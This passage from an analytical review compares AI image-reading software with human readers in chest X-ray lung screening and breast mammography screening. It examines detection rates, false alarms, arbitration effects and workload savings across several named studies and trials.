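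Even so, the doctors almost certainly raised fewer false alarms. If first readers had flagged all 2,882 referred films and every flag had been false, their rate would still be only about 1.1 per 100 films, compared with 6.5 for the program with the lowest rate. The software's rate might also be higher in daily use. Only 10,006 films from the first half of 2018 initially counted as normal, although the service takes about 116,000 a year, so the set probably leaves out many people with harmless old scars, which software often marks.

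The programs therefore found more lesions partly because they marked more of everything. The bell-curve model of suspicion, applied earlier to the Dutch readers, gives a rough estimate of this effect. If each false mark fell on a separate film, all three programs were about equally good at telling flagged films from normal ones, and Software C found the most lesions because it marked the most. An equally good program that found only 59.3% of the lesions, as the first readers did, would wrongly mark about 6% of normal films. The first readers probably wrongly marked far fewer, but they had the advantage of earlier films, which were available for 84% of examinations. The software had none.

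### What the Ishikawa films leave out

The study could not test whether software finds cancers that both doctors miss. Double reading had flagged all 1,847 positive films, and the researchers kept a film in the normal set only if no disease appeared within two years. A film with a cancer that both doctors missed and that was diagnosed a year later would be in neither set.

The study also used the specialist's verdict to decide which lesions were real, so by definition the specialist missed nothing, and a lesion that the first reader saw but the specialist wrongly dismissed didn't count. This standard assumes that the specialist would find the same lesions with software as the first reader, or with no first reader at all, so replacing the first reader can't lose a case. In practice, a first reader can point out a lesion that the specialist would have overlooked. The study doesn't separate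 those lesions from the rest, so it can't show whether specialists would do as well with software whose marks are mostly false.

Most of the lesions were probably not cancer. The researchers did not systematically follow up the flagged people or collect biopsy results. If cancer was as common as in Tochigi's municipal screening, the 320,329 examinations would have included about 260 cancers, so at least nine in ten referrals would have been for something else. The detection rates therefore measure how often the software flagged shadows that a specialist thought warranted a CT scan. Software that finds 77% of those shadows could find a much larger or smaller share of the cancers among them.

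The totals give a minimum for how many of the first readers' misses each program found. First readers missed about 750 of the 1,847 lesions. Even if Software C found every lesion that the first readers found, it must also have found about 330 (44%) of those they missed. For Software B, the minimum is only about 60 (8%). The true numbers are likely to be higher, since first readers also found some lesions that the software missed.

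In two of the published cases, whether software marked a nodule that the first reader had missed depended on the program. One was a subtle nodule in the left lower lung of a 71-year-old who had never smoked, which Software A and Software C marked but Software B did not. The other was a very subtle nodule in a 66-year-old, which only Software C marked.

### Starting from the diagnosis

Researchers can avoid using readers' reports as the answer key by starting with people who turned out to have cancer and going back to their films. Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023) did this in Sheffield in *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*. They ran Samsung's nodule software on 5,722 consecutive films that family doctors had requested in 2020 and 2021, then checked which patients the hospital's cancer team later diagnosed with cancer, and found 92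 (1.6%).

Radiologists had reported a suspicion of cancer in 66.3% of these patients, and the software had marked the right spot in 60.9%. Among people without cancer, the radiologists raised a false alarm in 2.0% and the software in 16.8%. If every positive result had led to a CT scan, the software would have caused 999 scans and the radiologists 171, but the radiologists would have found more cancers.

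A thoracic radiologist then reviewed the 92 films and could see the cancer on 75 of them. The reports had caught 80% of those visible cancers and the software 68%. Judging by the figures, the software had also correctly marked about five of the other 17, which the radiologist could not see even when looking for them. Some of those marks may have been luck, given how many the software made, but finding cancers like these would justify using a different type of second reader.

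Sheffield's result is not a fair measure of software in 2026. Samsung had trained this early version on films from a single South Korean centre, a fifth of them showing cancer, and Maiter's group suspects that it had seen too few of the harmless features common in healthy chests. The software marked the ends of first ribs, nipple shadows, a pacemaker and a breast implant. The study is more valuable for its method, because it used every film, at a realistic cancer rate, and checked the answers against diagnoses.

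*Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?* (Kvak, Chromcová and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller Czech test, which used 956 films from one month at Havířov Hospital. Software from the Prague company Carebot detected 19 of 21 lung lesions, or 90%, while six radiologists detected between 24% and 67%. Because there were so few lesions, the software's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 98%. Four of the six radiologists had less than five years' experience and no board certification. Two senior radiologists agreed on the correct answers by looking at the same films, so a film with a lesion that neither of them saw was counted as normal. Several of the researchers, including Kvak, worked for Carebot.

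Across the 34 studies in *A Systematic Review*, the software's sensitivity ranged from 56% to 96% and its specificity from 72% to 98%. These ranges reflect differences in the films and reference diagnoses as well as in the products. *AI-supported chest x-ray analysis for lung cancer detection*, a 2026 report by Erdos and Grabenhofer for Austria's health technology assessment institute, examined 15 studies of 14 products. When the software worked alone, its negative results were usually correct, as expected where few people have cancer, but its positive results were often wrong. None of the studies reported whether patients lived longer or better. The institute found the evidence insufficient to show that the software adds any benefit in Austrian hospitals.

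### Checking reports that are already finished

A check made after the report comes closer to counting what readers miss, because the reader has already committed to an answer. Topff and colleagues ran a four-step check of this kind on 25,104 films from a general hospital in Tilburg and a cancer centre in Amsterdam.

A neural network first examined each image for seven kinds of finding that could matter if missed, such as nodules, air around the lung and misplaced tubes. A separate program used fixed rules to extract the findings from the radiologist's report. The software flagged 5,289 images, or 21%, as having an unreported finding.

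A radiologist employed by Oxipit, the software's maker, then reviewed the flags at about three seconds each, which took less than five hours in all. The radiologist kept 47 films that seemed to show a finding that could have harmed the patient if missed. The hospitals' own radiologists looked at the 47 and confirmed 35. Of the 12 they rejected, seven showed no clear abnormality, three showed an old abnormality that had not changed, and two showed an abnormality that didn't matter.

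The 35 confirmed misses were 25 nodules, six small pockets of leaked air and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Thirteen of the nodules measured at least a centimetre. One was in a 63-year-old with ovarian cancer, whose film the radiologist had reported as normal. A CT scan showed that the cancer had spread to the lung.

The software therefore checked 717 films and raised 151 flags for each confirmed miss. Some false flags came from the wording of the reports rather than the images. In a sample of flagged cases, 18% of the reports used phrases such as "known extensive disease", which did not list each finding for the text program to match.

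Hwang, Park and colleagues reported a much higher yield in *Artificial intelligence system for identification of false-negative interpretations in chest radiographs* (2022). They ran software on 4,208 consecutive films that radiologists at one institution had called normal in March 2020. Three thoracic radiologists decided by majority vote which flagged films showed a relevant abnormality.

| Films checked | Number | Flagged | Confirmed misses | Films per miss | Flags per miss |
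|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilburg, all reports | 19,637 | 3,942 | 21 | 935 | 188 |
| Amsterdam, all reports | 5,467 | 1,347 | 14 | 391 | 96 |
| Hwang and colleagues, normal reports only | 4,208 | 694 | 103 | 41 | 7 |

Topff and colleagues attribute the difference to including every report and using a stricter definition of a relevant miss. Including every report can explain only a little of it. Radiologists had called 16,414 of the Dutch films normal, and even if all 35 misses were among them, the rate would be one per 469 films. The definition must account for much of the rest, since Hwang's group counted relevant abnormalities, while Topff's counted only those that could change the patient's outcome. The way findings were reviewed probably mattered too, because a panel of three is likely to uphold more findings than one person who spends three seconds on each.

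Neither figure is the number of lesions that radiologists missed. Nobody rechecked the 19,815 unflagged Dutch films, so any lesions that both the radiologist and the software overlooked went uncounted. Oxipit's reviewer had no earlier films for comparison and may have dismissed some real lesions. The check would also miss a tumour that the radiologist had seen but described as a scar, because the report mentioned it. The 35 misses are a minimum, and the true number could be several times higher.

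Hwang's group also sent the flagged films back to the radiologists who had first read them. The radiologists agreed with the software on about 50 of the 103 real abnormalities and about 40 of the 591 false alarms. Their second look removed 93% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed about half of the real abnormalities, even after the software had flagged them.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a needless referral does. With the radiologists' second look, the check does more good than harm as long as the harm of one needless referral is less than about 1.25 times the benefit of finding one abnormality. If every flag led straight to a referral, the benefit of finding one abnormality would have to outweigh the harm of nearly six needless referrals. A tuberculosis programme might accept that ratio more readily than a lung cancer programme, particularly since many of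 the abnormalities in Hwang's study may not have been cancer.

These were hospital patients, and most had been X-rayed for a clinical reason. Fewer screening films show disease, so finding each miss would mean checking more films, unless screening readers are much worse than hospital radiologists. Japanese first readers may well be worse than hospital radiologists at finding nodules, but the specialist's second read will already have caught some of the nodules the software could find.

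### 209 cancers and no comparison group

The largest recent study found cancer in people nobody had suspected of having it. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania ran software on 494,688 routine films between January 2025 and August 2026. The hospitals had taken the films for many reasons, including injuries. Doctors selected 4,288 examinations for follow-up and diagnosed 209 new cancers, or one for every 2,367 films and one for every 21 examinations selected for follow-up.

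The study can't show how many of the 209 cancers radiologists would have missed without the software, because radiologists read the images as well. The software flagged possible abnormalities, radiologists reviewed the films, and an outside panel reviewed the flagged ones again before anyone had a CT scan or biopsy. A radiologist working without the software would have noticed some of the 209 tumours, perhaps most of them.

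The yield alone doesn't show whether software finds cancers that radiologists miss, because it depends mostly on who has an X-ray. Radiologists in Sheffield, working without software, read 5,722 films and raised suspicion in 61 people who had cancer. That is about 25 times the rate in the Central European study, and the obvious reason is that family doctors had sent the Sheffield patients for X-rays because something was wrong. To count what radiologists missed, the hospitals in the Central European study would have had to record the radiologist's verdict before showing the software's marks, or withhold the software from a random half of the patients, as Nam's group did in Korea.

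In the British LungIMPACT trial, 53 lung cancer patients had films that only the software classed as abnormal. If it marked the tumour in all of them, then readers missed and the software caught about one in ten of the trial's lung cancers. Readers might have missed more without the software's marks in view.

Daniel Kvak, Carebot's chief technology officer, presented the Central European results and argued that the software finds patients earlier. Among people with a first diagnosis of lung cancer, 44.1% were at stages I to III, compared with 29.3% of people with cancers that doctors already knew about or had treated. This is the wrong comparison because people with known cancer have often had it for some time, so their stages are a poor guide to the stage at which new patients would have been diagnosed without software. The finding about age is more useful, since nearly half of the new patients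 were younger than 55 or older than 75 and would not have been invited to the Czech CT screening programme.

*Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* found a similar yield from CT scans among outpatients who were seeing doctors about something other than their lungs. Of the 512 patients who had a CT scan after software marked a nodule on their film, 36 (7%) had lung cancer, another 141 had nodules that needed monitoring, and 114 had active infections. But doctors ordered a scan for fewer than a third of the people whose films the software had marked. Nobody knows how many of the others had cancer, and the figures do not show what a radiologist would have found unaided.

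### Lesions that escape both

Ohlmann-Knafo, Ramanauskas and colleagues (2022), in *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays*, measured how often software finds nodules that readers miss. Eight readers in Germany and Lithuania, half of them trainees, read 247 films from a public Japanese collection that includes nodules of known type. The readers found 66% of the nodules on average and missed about 53 each. Oxipit's software then checked the films that each reader had called clear and flagged 42% of the missed nodules.

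The collection grades each nodule by how easy it is to see. The last column below comes from the sensitivities in the study.

| How visible the nodule is | Reader alone | Reader and software | Reader's misses that software caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (easiest) | 100% | 100% | none to catch |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| 3 | 73% | 85% | 44% |
| 2 | 44% | 76% | 57% |
| 1 (hardest) | 17% | 39% | 27% |

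Software helped most with nodules that were hard but not extremely hard to see. In the hardest group, readers missed 83% of the nodules, and the software caught only about a quarter of those. In Ishikawa, all three programs also did worse as lesions became fainter, and detection fell most steeply between "subtle" and "very subtle".

The software also helped weak readers more than strong ones. It flagged 41 of the 82 nodules missed by the reader with the most misses, but only nine of the 31 missed by the reader with the fewest. A strong reader's misses are mostly the faintest nodules, which software tends to miss too. This fits the case for pairing software with a less experienced reader and suggests that a programme whose second reader has 40 years' experience should expect less from the software.

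Another doctor would probably have caught about as many misses as the software did. If two readers who each find 66% of nodules overlapped as much as those in Geijer and Geijer's double-reading experiments, the second would catch 34% to 46% of the nodules the first missed. On this evidence, software's errors overlap with a doctor's about as much as another doctor's do. The software also raised more false alarms than the second doctors in those experiments, lowering average specificity from 76% to 66%. When another radiologist screened the software's flags first, specificity fell only to 73%, and 37% of the misses were still caught.

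The test probably overstates the benefit because Ohlmann-Knafo and colleagues assumed that a reader would accept every correct flag, whereas the radiologists in Hwang's study accepted only half. Oxipit employees also worked on the Ohlmann-Knafo study.

Cancers that doctors have missed in real practice are a harder test, and the one recent study that used them was tiny. Researchers in Cleveland took films from a teaching collection on which the first report had mentioned no nodule and the patient later turned out to have lung cancer. *FDA-cleared chest x-ray AI shows great promise in missed lung cancer detection* (2026), an account by the software's maker, Qure.ai, gives a detection rate of 26.7%. It doesn't give the number of cancers, but its percentages all fit a total of 15, of which the software would have found four. With so few cancers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to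 55%. The account also gives no false-alarm rate. The result offers little support for the idea that software detects most of what doctors overlook, since the software also missed nearly three-quarters of these cancers.

Part of the overlap between what software and doctors miss comes from the X-ray itself. *A Systematic Review* reports that software found only 30% of nodules at the hila, the roots of the lungs where the large vessels enter, and 44% in the lower lungs. It also did poorly with ground-glass lesions, which are hazy instead of solid. Doctors miss many cancers near the hila too, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*. It cites another study in which software found 50% to 64% of cancers in such blind spots. Still, software may detect a faint trace that a doctor misses, or the reverse, and the same paper shows several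 tumours near the hila that software detected before the doctors did.

Software also misses cancers that few doctors would. Maiter and colleagues examined 22 visible cancers that Samsung's program had missed in Sheffield. Fourteen were masses more than three centimetres across, and four had collapsed part of the lung. Samsung had trained the program to find nodules, which are smaller by definition, so it could leave a large tumour unmarked. A doctor reading the same film would usually catch these mistakes, but nobody would if software cleared films alone.

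### Newer software at screening prevalence

Recent chest networks score far higher than the ones Philips tested in 2018. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, trained a network on films from Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok, which supplied 874,858 in all. On nearly 20,000 films kept out of training, the network's average ranking score over nine conditions was 0.994, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.970 on films from 13 other Thai hospitals. Philips's best average was 0.72, but on different films and a different list of conditions.

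These scores show that the network can closely reproduce what chest radiologists conclude from a film, but not that it finds what they miss. Radiologists set the correct answers, so a network that marked a tumour they had overlooked would have lost points.

The films also differed greatly from those in a screening programme, since more than 40% of them showed disease. On the Siriraj films, the network averaged 92.4% sensitivity and 98.6% specificity. If it kept those figures for a single disease in a programme where 50 of 10,000 people were ill, it would find 46 of them and raise about 139 false alarms, so a quarter of its positive results would be right. At Tochigi's lung cancer rate, about eight in 10,000, only one in 20 would be right. The 98.6% is also an average for one condition at a time, and the network checks each film for nine. A healthy person's chance of at least one false alarm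 could therefore be anywhere from about 1.4% to nearly 13%, depending on how often the false alarms fall on the same films.

Chamveha's group also asked five thoracic radiologists how far they agreed with the software, and reported agreement on 93.6% of films. But a film counted as agreement even if the radiologist added findings to those the software had flagged, so a film on which the software marked an enlarged heart but missed a nodule could raise the agreement rate. That may be a reasonable way to judge whether doctors find a tool usable, but a screening programme would need to count the nodule as a miss.

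The Thai team, like the groups in Ishikawa, Sheffield and the Netherlands, tested software built for medical images. None of them tried a general-purpose AI model, so their results don't indicate how one would perform as a second reader.

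## What happened when software replaced a reader in breast screening

Yoshida and colleagues ran their software on old chest films, so no doctor had to decide whether to act on its marks. Breast screening programmes have gone further and used software in daily reading. Their problem is much like Japan's. In many European programmes two people read every mammogram, nearly all the mammograms are normal, and readers are scarce. But the trials used the software in different ways, and only some tested it as a second reader.

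### Software that decides how many people read

Sweden's MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In one group, Transpara software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to switch on the marks only after looking for themselves. They could see the score from the start, and were told to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without software.

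Radiologists did 61,248 reads in the software group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 1,110 women with it and 1,027 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Those figures don't show how many cancers each method missed. To measure that, the researchers waited at least two years and counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group.

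MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, so they had to rule out an interval cancer rate in the software group more than 1.2 times that of ordinary double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.2, so the software group met the criterion for non-inferiority.

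The same range includes 1, which would mean no difference. The true rate with software could be anywhere from a third lower than with double reading to 18% higher. The difference could be anywhere from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the double-reading group, and a gap of 11 could easily arise by chance. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing*, reports a 12% reduction but quotes the researchers' warning that the study "was not powered to show superiority". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need over a million women to have a good chance of confirming it.

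Sensitivity was 80.5% with software and 73.8% without, a larger difference than chance would readily explain, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here means the share of known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of about 420 with software and 262 of about 355 without. Randomisation should have given the two groups roughly equal numbers of cancers, yet the software group had about 65 more known ones. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists would have found some of them at a later screen, and others might never have mattered.

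Earlier detection may still have helped these women, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Cancers still confined to the milk ducts rose from 45 to 68, but the least dangerous grade did not increase. If the software is bringing diagnoses forward rather than finding harmless cancers, radiologists should find fewer cancers at the next round in the group screened with it.

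The main limitation of MASAI as evidence about second readers is that the software's assessment never counted as a read. The radiologist who read alone knew the software's score and often saw its marks. The trial therefore supports combining assisted reading with triage, but can't show how much each contributed. It also covered only one product, one make of X-ray machine and one screening round.

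Screening programmes in Denmark and Germany have had similar results in routine use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while the amount of reading fell by 33.5%. It also reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with software and 5.7 without it. Neither study was randomised, so other differences between the women or the readers could explain part of the gain.

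### Software in place of one radiologist

The closest test of substitution was the ScreenTrustCAD trial at a Stockholm hospital, described in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023). Two radiologists and software from the Korean company Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists who could see the software's score and marks discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

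| Initial readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| Software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing the second radiologist with software would have found 19 cancers that neither radiologist flagged and missed eight that only the second radiologist flagged. The software had marked the right spot in all 19. No chest study provides evidence this good that software can find different cancers than a second doctor would, though both numbers are small.

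For every 100,000 women screened, replacing one reader with software would save 100,000 reads and add 1,562 discussions. Even if each discussion took as long as five reads, the net saving would be equivalent to about 92,000 reads. Using software alone would save more, but nobody would look at the 94% of mammograms it did not flag.

Only 124 women in the trial lacked a verdict from a second radiologist, so the researchers mostly inferred the effect of substitution instead of testing it. The radiologists who discussed flagged scans saw all three readers' verdicts, so when they considered a software flag, they often knew that two colleagues had seen nothing. Dembrower and colleagues think this led the radiologists to dismiss some cancers that the software had found. It may also have made false alarms easier to dismiss. If radiologists saw only one colleague's "normal" verdict, they might recall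 more women, and the 4% fall in recalls might disappear.

Figures in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* suggest that the discussions were too strict with the software. The discussions led to recalls for 4.6% of the mammograms that only the software had flagged and 14.2% of those that only one radiologist had flagged. But 22% of the women recalled after a flag from the software alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone. Overall, a flag from the software alone was about twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, even though it was only about a third as likely to lead to a recall.

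The trial can't show how many cancers were wrongly dismissed in the discussions, because only recalled women had further tests. The researchers plan to check for interval cancers later. Lunit helped fund the trial.

### What arbitration took away

Two British studies from 2026 ran Google's software on old NHS mammograms and looked at cancers that appeared after the original screen. Both followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include interval cancers and those found at the next screen, three years later. Google employees worked on both studies. The studies seem to share two screening services, so their results are not independent.

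*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the software with the first human reader on the mammograms of 115,973 women. The software flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer during the 39 months, and the reader flagged 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the software and 95.2% for the reader. The software also flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the tumour itself in only 58% of those cases.

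Kelly's group then simulated replacing the second reader with software. Detection rose by 18% to 20%, depending on how the service handled disagreements. A cancer counted as detected if either reader flagged it, before arbitration. Initial human reads fell by 46%, from 249,916 to 133,943, while arbitration reads rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time fell by 32%.

Warren and colleagues tested what effect arbitration would have. For 45,602 women from two London centres, they combined the first reader's original verdict with either the second reader's or the software's. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each centre's usual rules. The table gives the number of women with cancer who were flagged before arbitration and the number the arbitrators would have recalled, calculated from the study's percentages.

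| When the cancer came to light | Women | Two readers: before, after | Reader and software: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 352, 326 | 349, 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21, 8 | 44, 12 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 30, 13 | 80, 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403, 347 | 473, 356 |

A human reader paired with software flagged 124 women whose cancers the original screening had missed, compared with 51 for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 31 and 21, removing nearly all of the software's apparent advantage in early detection. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with software and 48.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was about the same, at 96.8% and 96.5%. Replacing the second reader with software therefore passed the study's non-inferiority test.

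The arbitrators overruled 93 correct software calls, 80 of them for cancers that the original screening had missed. However, the study counted a call as correct if the woman had cancer, wherever the software had placed its mark. Experts had recorded the tumour's location for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these women, the software had marked only the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to dismiss those marks. In 24, the software had marked the cancer and nothing else. The rest had a mixture of right and wrong marks, or a second cancer that the software had missed.

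Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbitrators. They were available in three-quarters of the 93 overruled cases, but in only about half of all the software group's arbitrated cases. A slow-growing cancer may look unchanged from three years before, which makes it easy to dismiss as harmless. The arbitrators may also have trusted the software less because it did not use earlier images. They were wrong to overrule it in those 93 cases, but they correctly dismissed 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, so accepting all its flags would have been far worse.

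Both centres halved their initial reads, or cut them by 46% after allowing for women whose mammograms the software could not process. The increase in arbitration depended heavily on local rules. Arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a read, the centres would save 36% and 44% of their reading time, respectively.

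Older simulations had to assume what arbitrators would do. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, used 275,900 past examinations. When the software disagreed with the first reader and no record of arbitration existed, they used the original second reader's decision. A cancer that only the software had flagged could therefore never count as found, and sensitivity in the British data fell from 86.1% to 83.9%. Kelly's group assumed instead that arbitrators would uphold every correct flag. Warren's result lies between the two, and is much closer to no change than to a gain of 18%.

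*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pools studies that tested software as an independent reader and finds detection almost unchanged, at 0.98 times that of two people. At least three of these studies made Sharma's assumption, so the pooled figure probably understates what software could add. The review also includes a German simulation that used the OR rule with no arbitration, in which replacing one reader with software would have raised recalls from 13% to as much as 25% without finding any more cancers.

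Warren's readers knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, which may have changed how they judged borderline cases. Kelly's group also ran the software live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The software, using a threshold based on older mammograms, flagged 11% to 12% of women, compared with 4% to 5% for the first readers. The researchers had to reset the threshold within weeks. The arbitrators would have had far more cases at the original setting than the simulation predicted.

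### Software added to two readers

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Aberdeen that added software to the usual two human readers without reducing the work of either. The two readers examined each mammogram and settled any disagreement without seeing the software's results. If they had decided against a recall but the software's result favoured one, one or more other readers reviewed the mammogram.

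The software flagged 1,345 women whom the ordinary process had cleared. The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found cancer in 11, seven of whom had invasive cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra read raised the total by about 10%. Ordinary arbitration had already dismissed four of the 11 cases.

Reviewers spent under 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged mammograms and under a minute on most of the rest. They dismissed 1,290, just over half because the area looked no different on earlier mammograms and another 30% because it showed harmless features. Without follow-up for interval cancers, nobody knows how many of those dismissals were wrong, but the London results suggest that some probably were.

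The extra read increased human reads by 6% and recalls by 11%. To offset the extra work, de Vries and colleagues simulated a cautious form of substitution. The software acted as second reader only when it agreed with the first reader that a mammogram was normal, and a second person read all the others. This would have cut reads by 37% and missed none of the cancers that routine screening found. Combined with the extra review, it would still have found the 11 additional cancers, left recalls almost unchanged and cut reads by 19% to 31%, depending on whether three people, two or one reviewed each flag.

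This seems the most attractive arrangement in these studies, but the saving was only simulated. A first reader might read differently knowing that software could be the only other reader. A computing fault also kept the software from processing 4,992 women's images, and its rules excluded another 1,260 women. Any programme that dismissed its second readers would need someone to cover such cases.

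### Three diseases in one photograph

Mammography screening looks for one disease, whereas a chest film can show many. Retinal photographs, which can also show several diseases, offer a partial test of how this difference affects replacing a reader with software. Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, studied 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a Seoul hospital, looking for diabetic damage, blocked retinal veins and age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. They simulated a system in which one specialist and the software read each photograph, and a second specialist's original verdict settled disagreements.

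Human reads per photograph fell from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11 for each disease. For diabetic damage and blocked veins, accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. For macular degeneration, sensitivity was 84%, 92% or 95%, depending on which specialists worked with the software, compared with 84.5% for people alone. The specialists agreed least about this disease, with one calling 7.8% of photographs positive and another 17.4%.

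The researchers calculated the workload separately for each disease, but in practice a reader checks each photograph for all three at once. The software and the first specialist disagreed on 7% to 11% of photographs for macular degeneration, about 2% for diabetic damage and 7% for blocked veins. If these disagreements fell on different photographs, up to a fifth of all photographs would need another reader. Adding diseases therefore reduces the saving in work, even when the software performs well on each one.

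The study provides less evidence about accuracy. The three specialists whose verdicts made up the human result also supplied most of the reference answers, which favours human reading. Arbitration was a simple vote, so no arbitrator looked at the software's mark and decided whether to accept it. Baek works for VUNO, which makes the software.

### What carries over to chest films

The findings on arbitration should apply to chest screening. In both fields, software often disagrees with readers, most of the findings that only software flags are wrong, and a tired or sceptical arbitrator will dismiss some of the correct ones. In Hwang, chest radiologists rejected about half of the real abnormalities that software flagged. Software found 62% to 77% of lesions in Ishikawa, but that was before arbitration, so a chest programme should expect a smaller share to remain afterwards.

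The software may compare less well with human readers in chest screening than it did in the breast trials, because the readers can often consult earlier images. In Kelly's study it performed best with women attending for the first time, recalling 7.1% of them, compared with the first reader's 11.8%. On repeat screens, where readers had earlier mammograms to consult, it recalled more women than they did. Japanese chest screening is yearly, and in Ishikawa the doctors had earlier films for 84% of examinations, so most of the work would be repeat screening. An arbitrator with the earlier films could remove many of the false alarms, but Tochigi's remote readers don't have those films.

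The safety of replacing a whole reader in breast screening does not carry over to chest screening, because breast cancer software covers the disease that the second radiologist is looking for, while Tochigi's nodule software covers only part of the second chest reader's job. Tuberculosis, heart disease and the other conditions that reader looks for would each need their own test, as in the retinal study, and software that looked for all of them would send more films to arbitration.

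Sweden and Britain also had people to settle disagreements between readers before they tried software. Tokyo's committees and Tochigi's third reader could do this for chest films. But the breast results are a poor guide where the second doctor's reading is final, as in the Japanese health ministry's specimen table. If software replaced the first reader there, one doctor would both read the film and decide whether to accept the software's flag. If it replaced the second, its reading would override the doctor's unless the programme changed the rule.

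A wrong recall is also a greater burden after a chest film. In ScreenTrustCAD, the 1,716 recalled women had more images taken, and 414 of them had a biopsy, which found cancer in 269. Doctors made these diagnoses within three months of the mammogram. Working up a lung nodule can take longer, so a chest trial that counted only cancers diagnosed within three months would miss some. Tuberculosis is closer to breast cancer in this respect because it can be diagnosed with a sputum test.

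The breast trials' follow-up would be harder to match in a chest trial. MASAI's researchers linked their records to a regional cancer registry, whereas the Ishikawa researchers did not systematically follow up the people doctors had referred. Maiter's group in Sheffield did match chest films to later diagnoses, so the method is feasible. The bigger obstacle is again the low rate of lung cancer. At Tochigi's rate, a chest trial would need around 320,000 people in each group to find as many cancers as MASAI's control group did.

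Finding more cancers may also help less on chest films than on mammograms. Hernström and colleagues point out that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, so finding small invasive tumours sooner has a reasonable chance of helping. The PLCO trial found no reduction in lung cancer deaths from screening with chest films.

A chest programme could copy ScreenTrustCAD's design directly, because both doctors still read every film. Tochigi's procedure is already close to it, except that the two doctors record a result only after seeing the software's marks. If the service also recorded each doctor's first impression before showing the marks, it could see which confirmed cancers each doctor and the software had flagged independently, and estimate how many it would miss if the software replaced either doctor.

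## Whether it saves work or adds it

In the British breast studies, replacing one reader with software roughly halved the initial reads but sent more mammograms to arbitration. A chest programme would face the same trade-off. Whether it saved time would depend on how many films the software marked and how long doctors spent on each one.

### Adding up the reads

A programme's reading time is the sum of its first reads, second reads and arbitrations, each multiplied by the time it takes:

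total time = first reads × *t*₁ + second reads × *t*₂ + arbitrations × *t*₃

The arbitration time has to count everyone present. If three doctors discuss a film for one minute, that is three minutes of doctors' time.

Suppose two doctors each read *N* films at *t* minutes per film, and software then replaces one of them. The programme saves *N* reads but has to do *E* extra arbitrations:

time saved = *N* × *t* − *E* × *t*₃

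Even perfect software can save at most half of the reading, *N* × *t*, when it replaces one of two human readers. If only one person reads each radiograph now, using software as a second reader can only add work.

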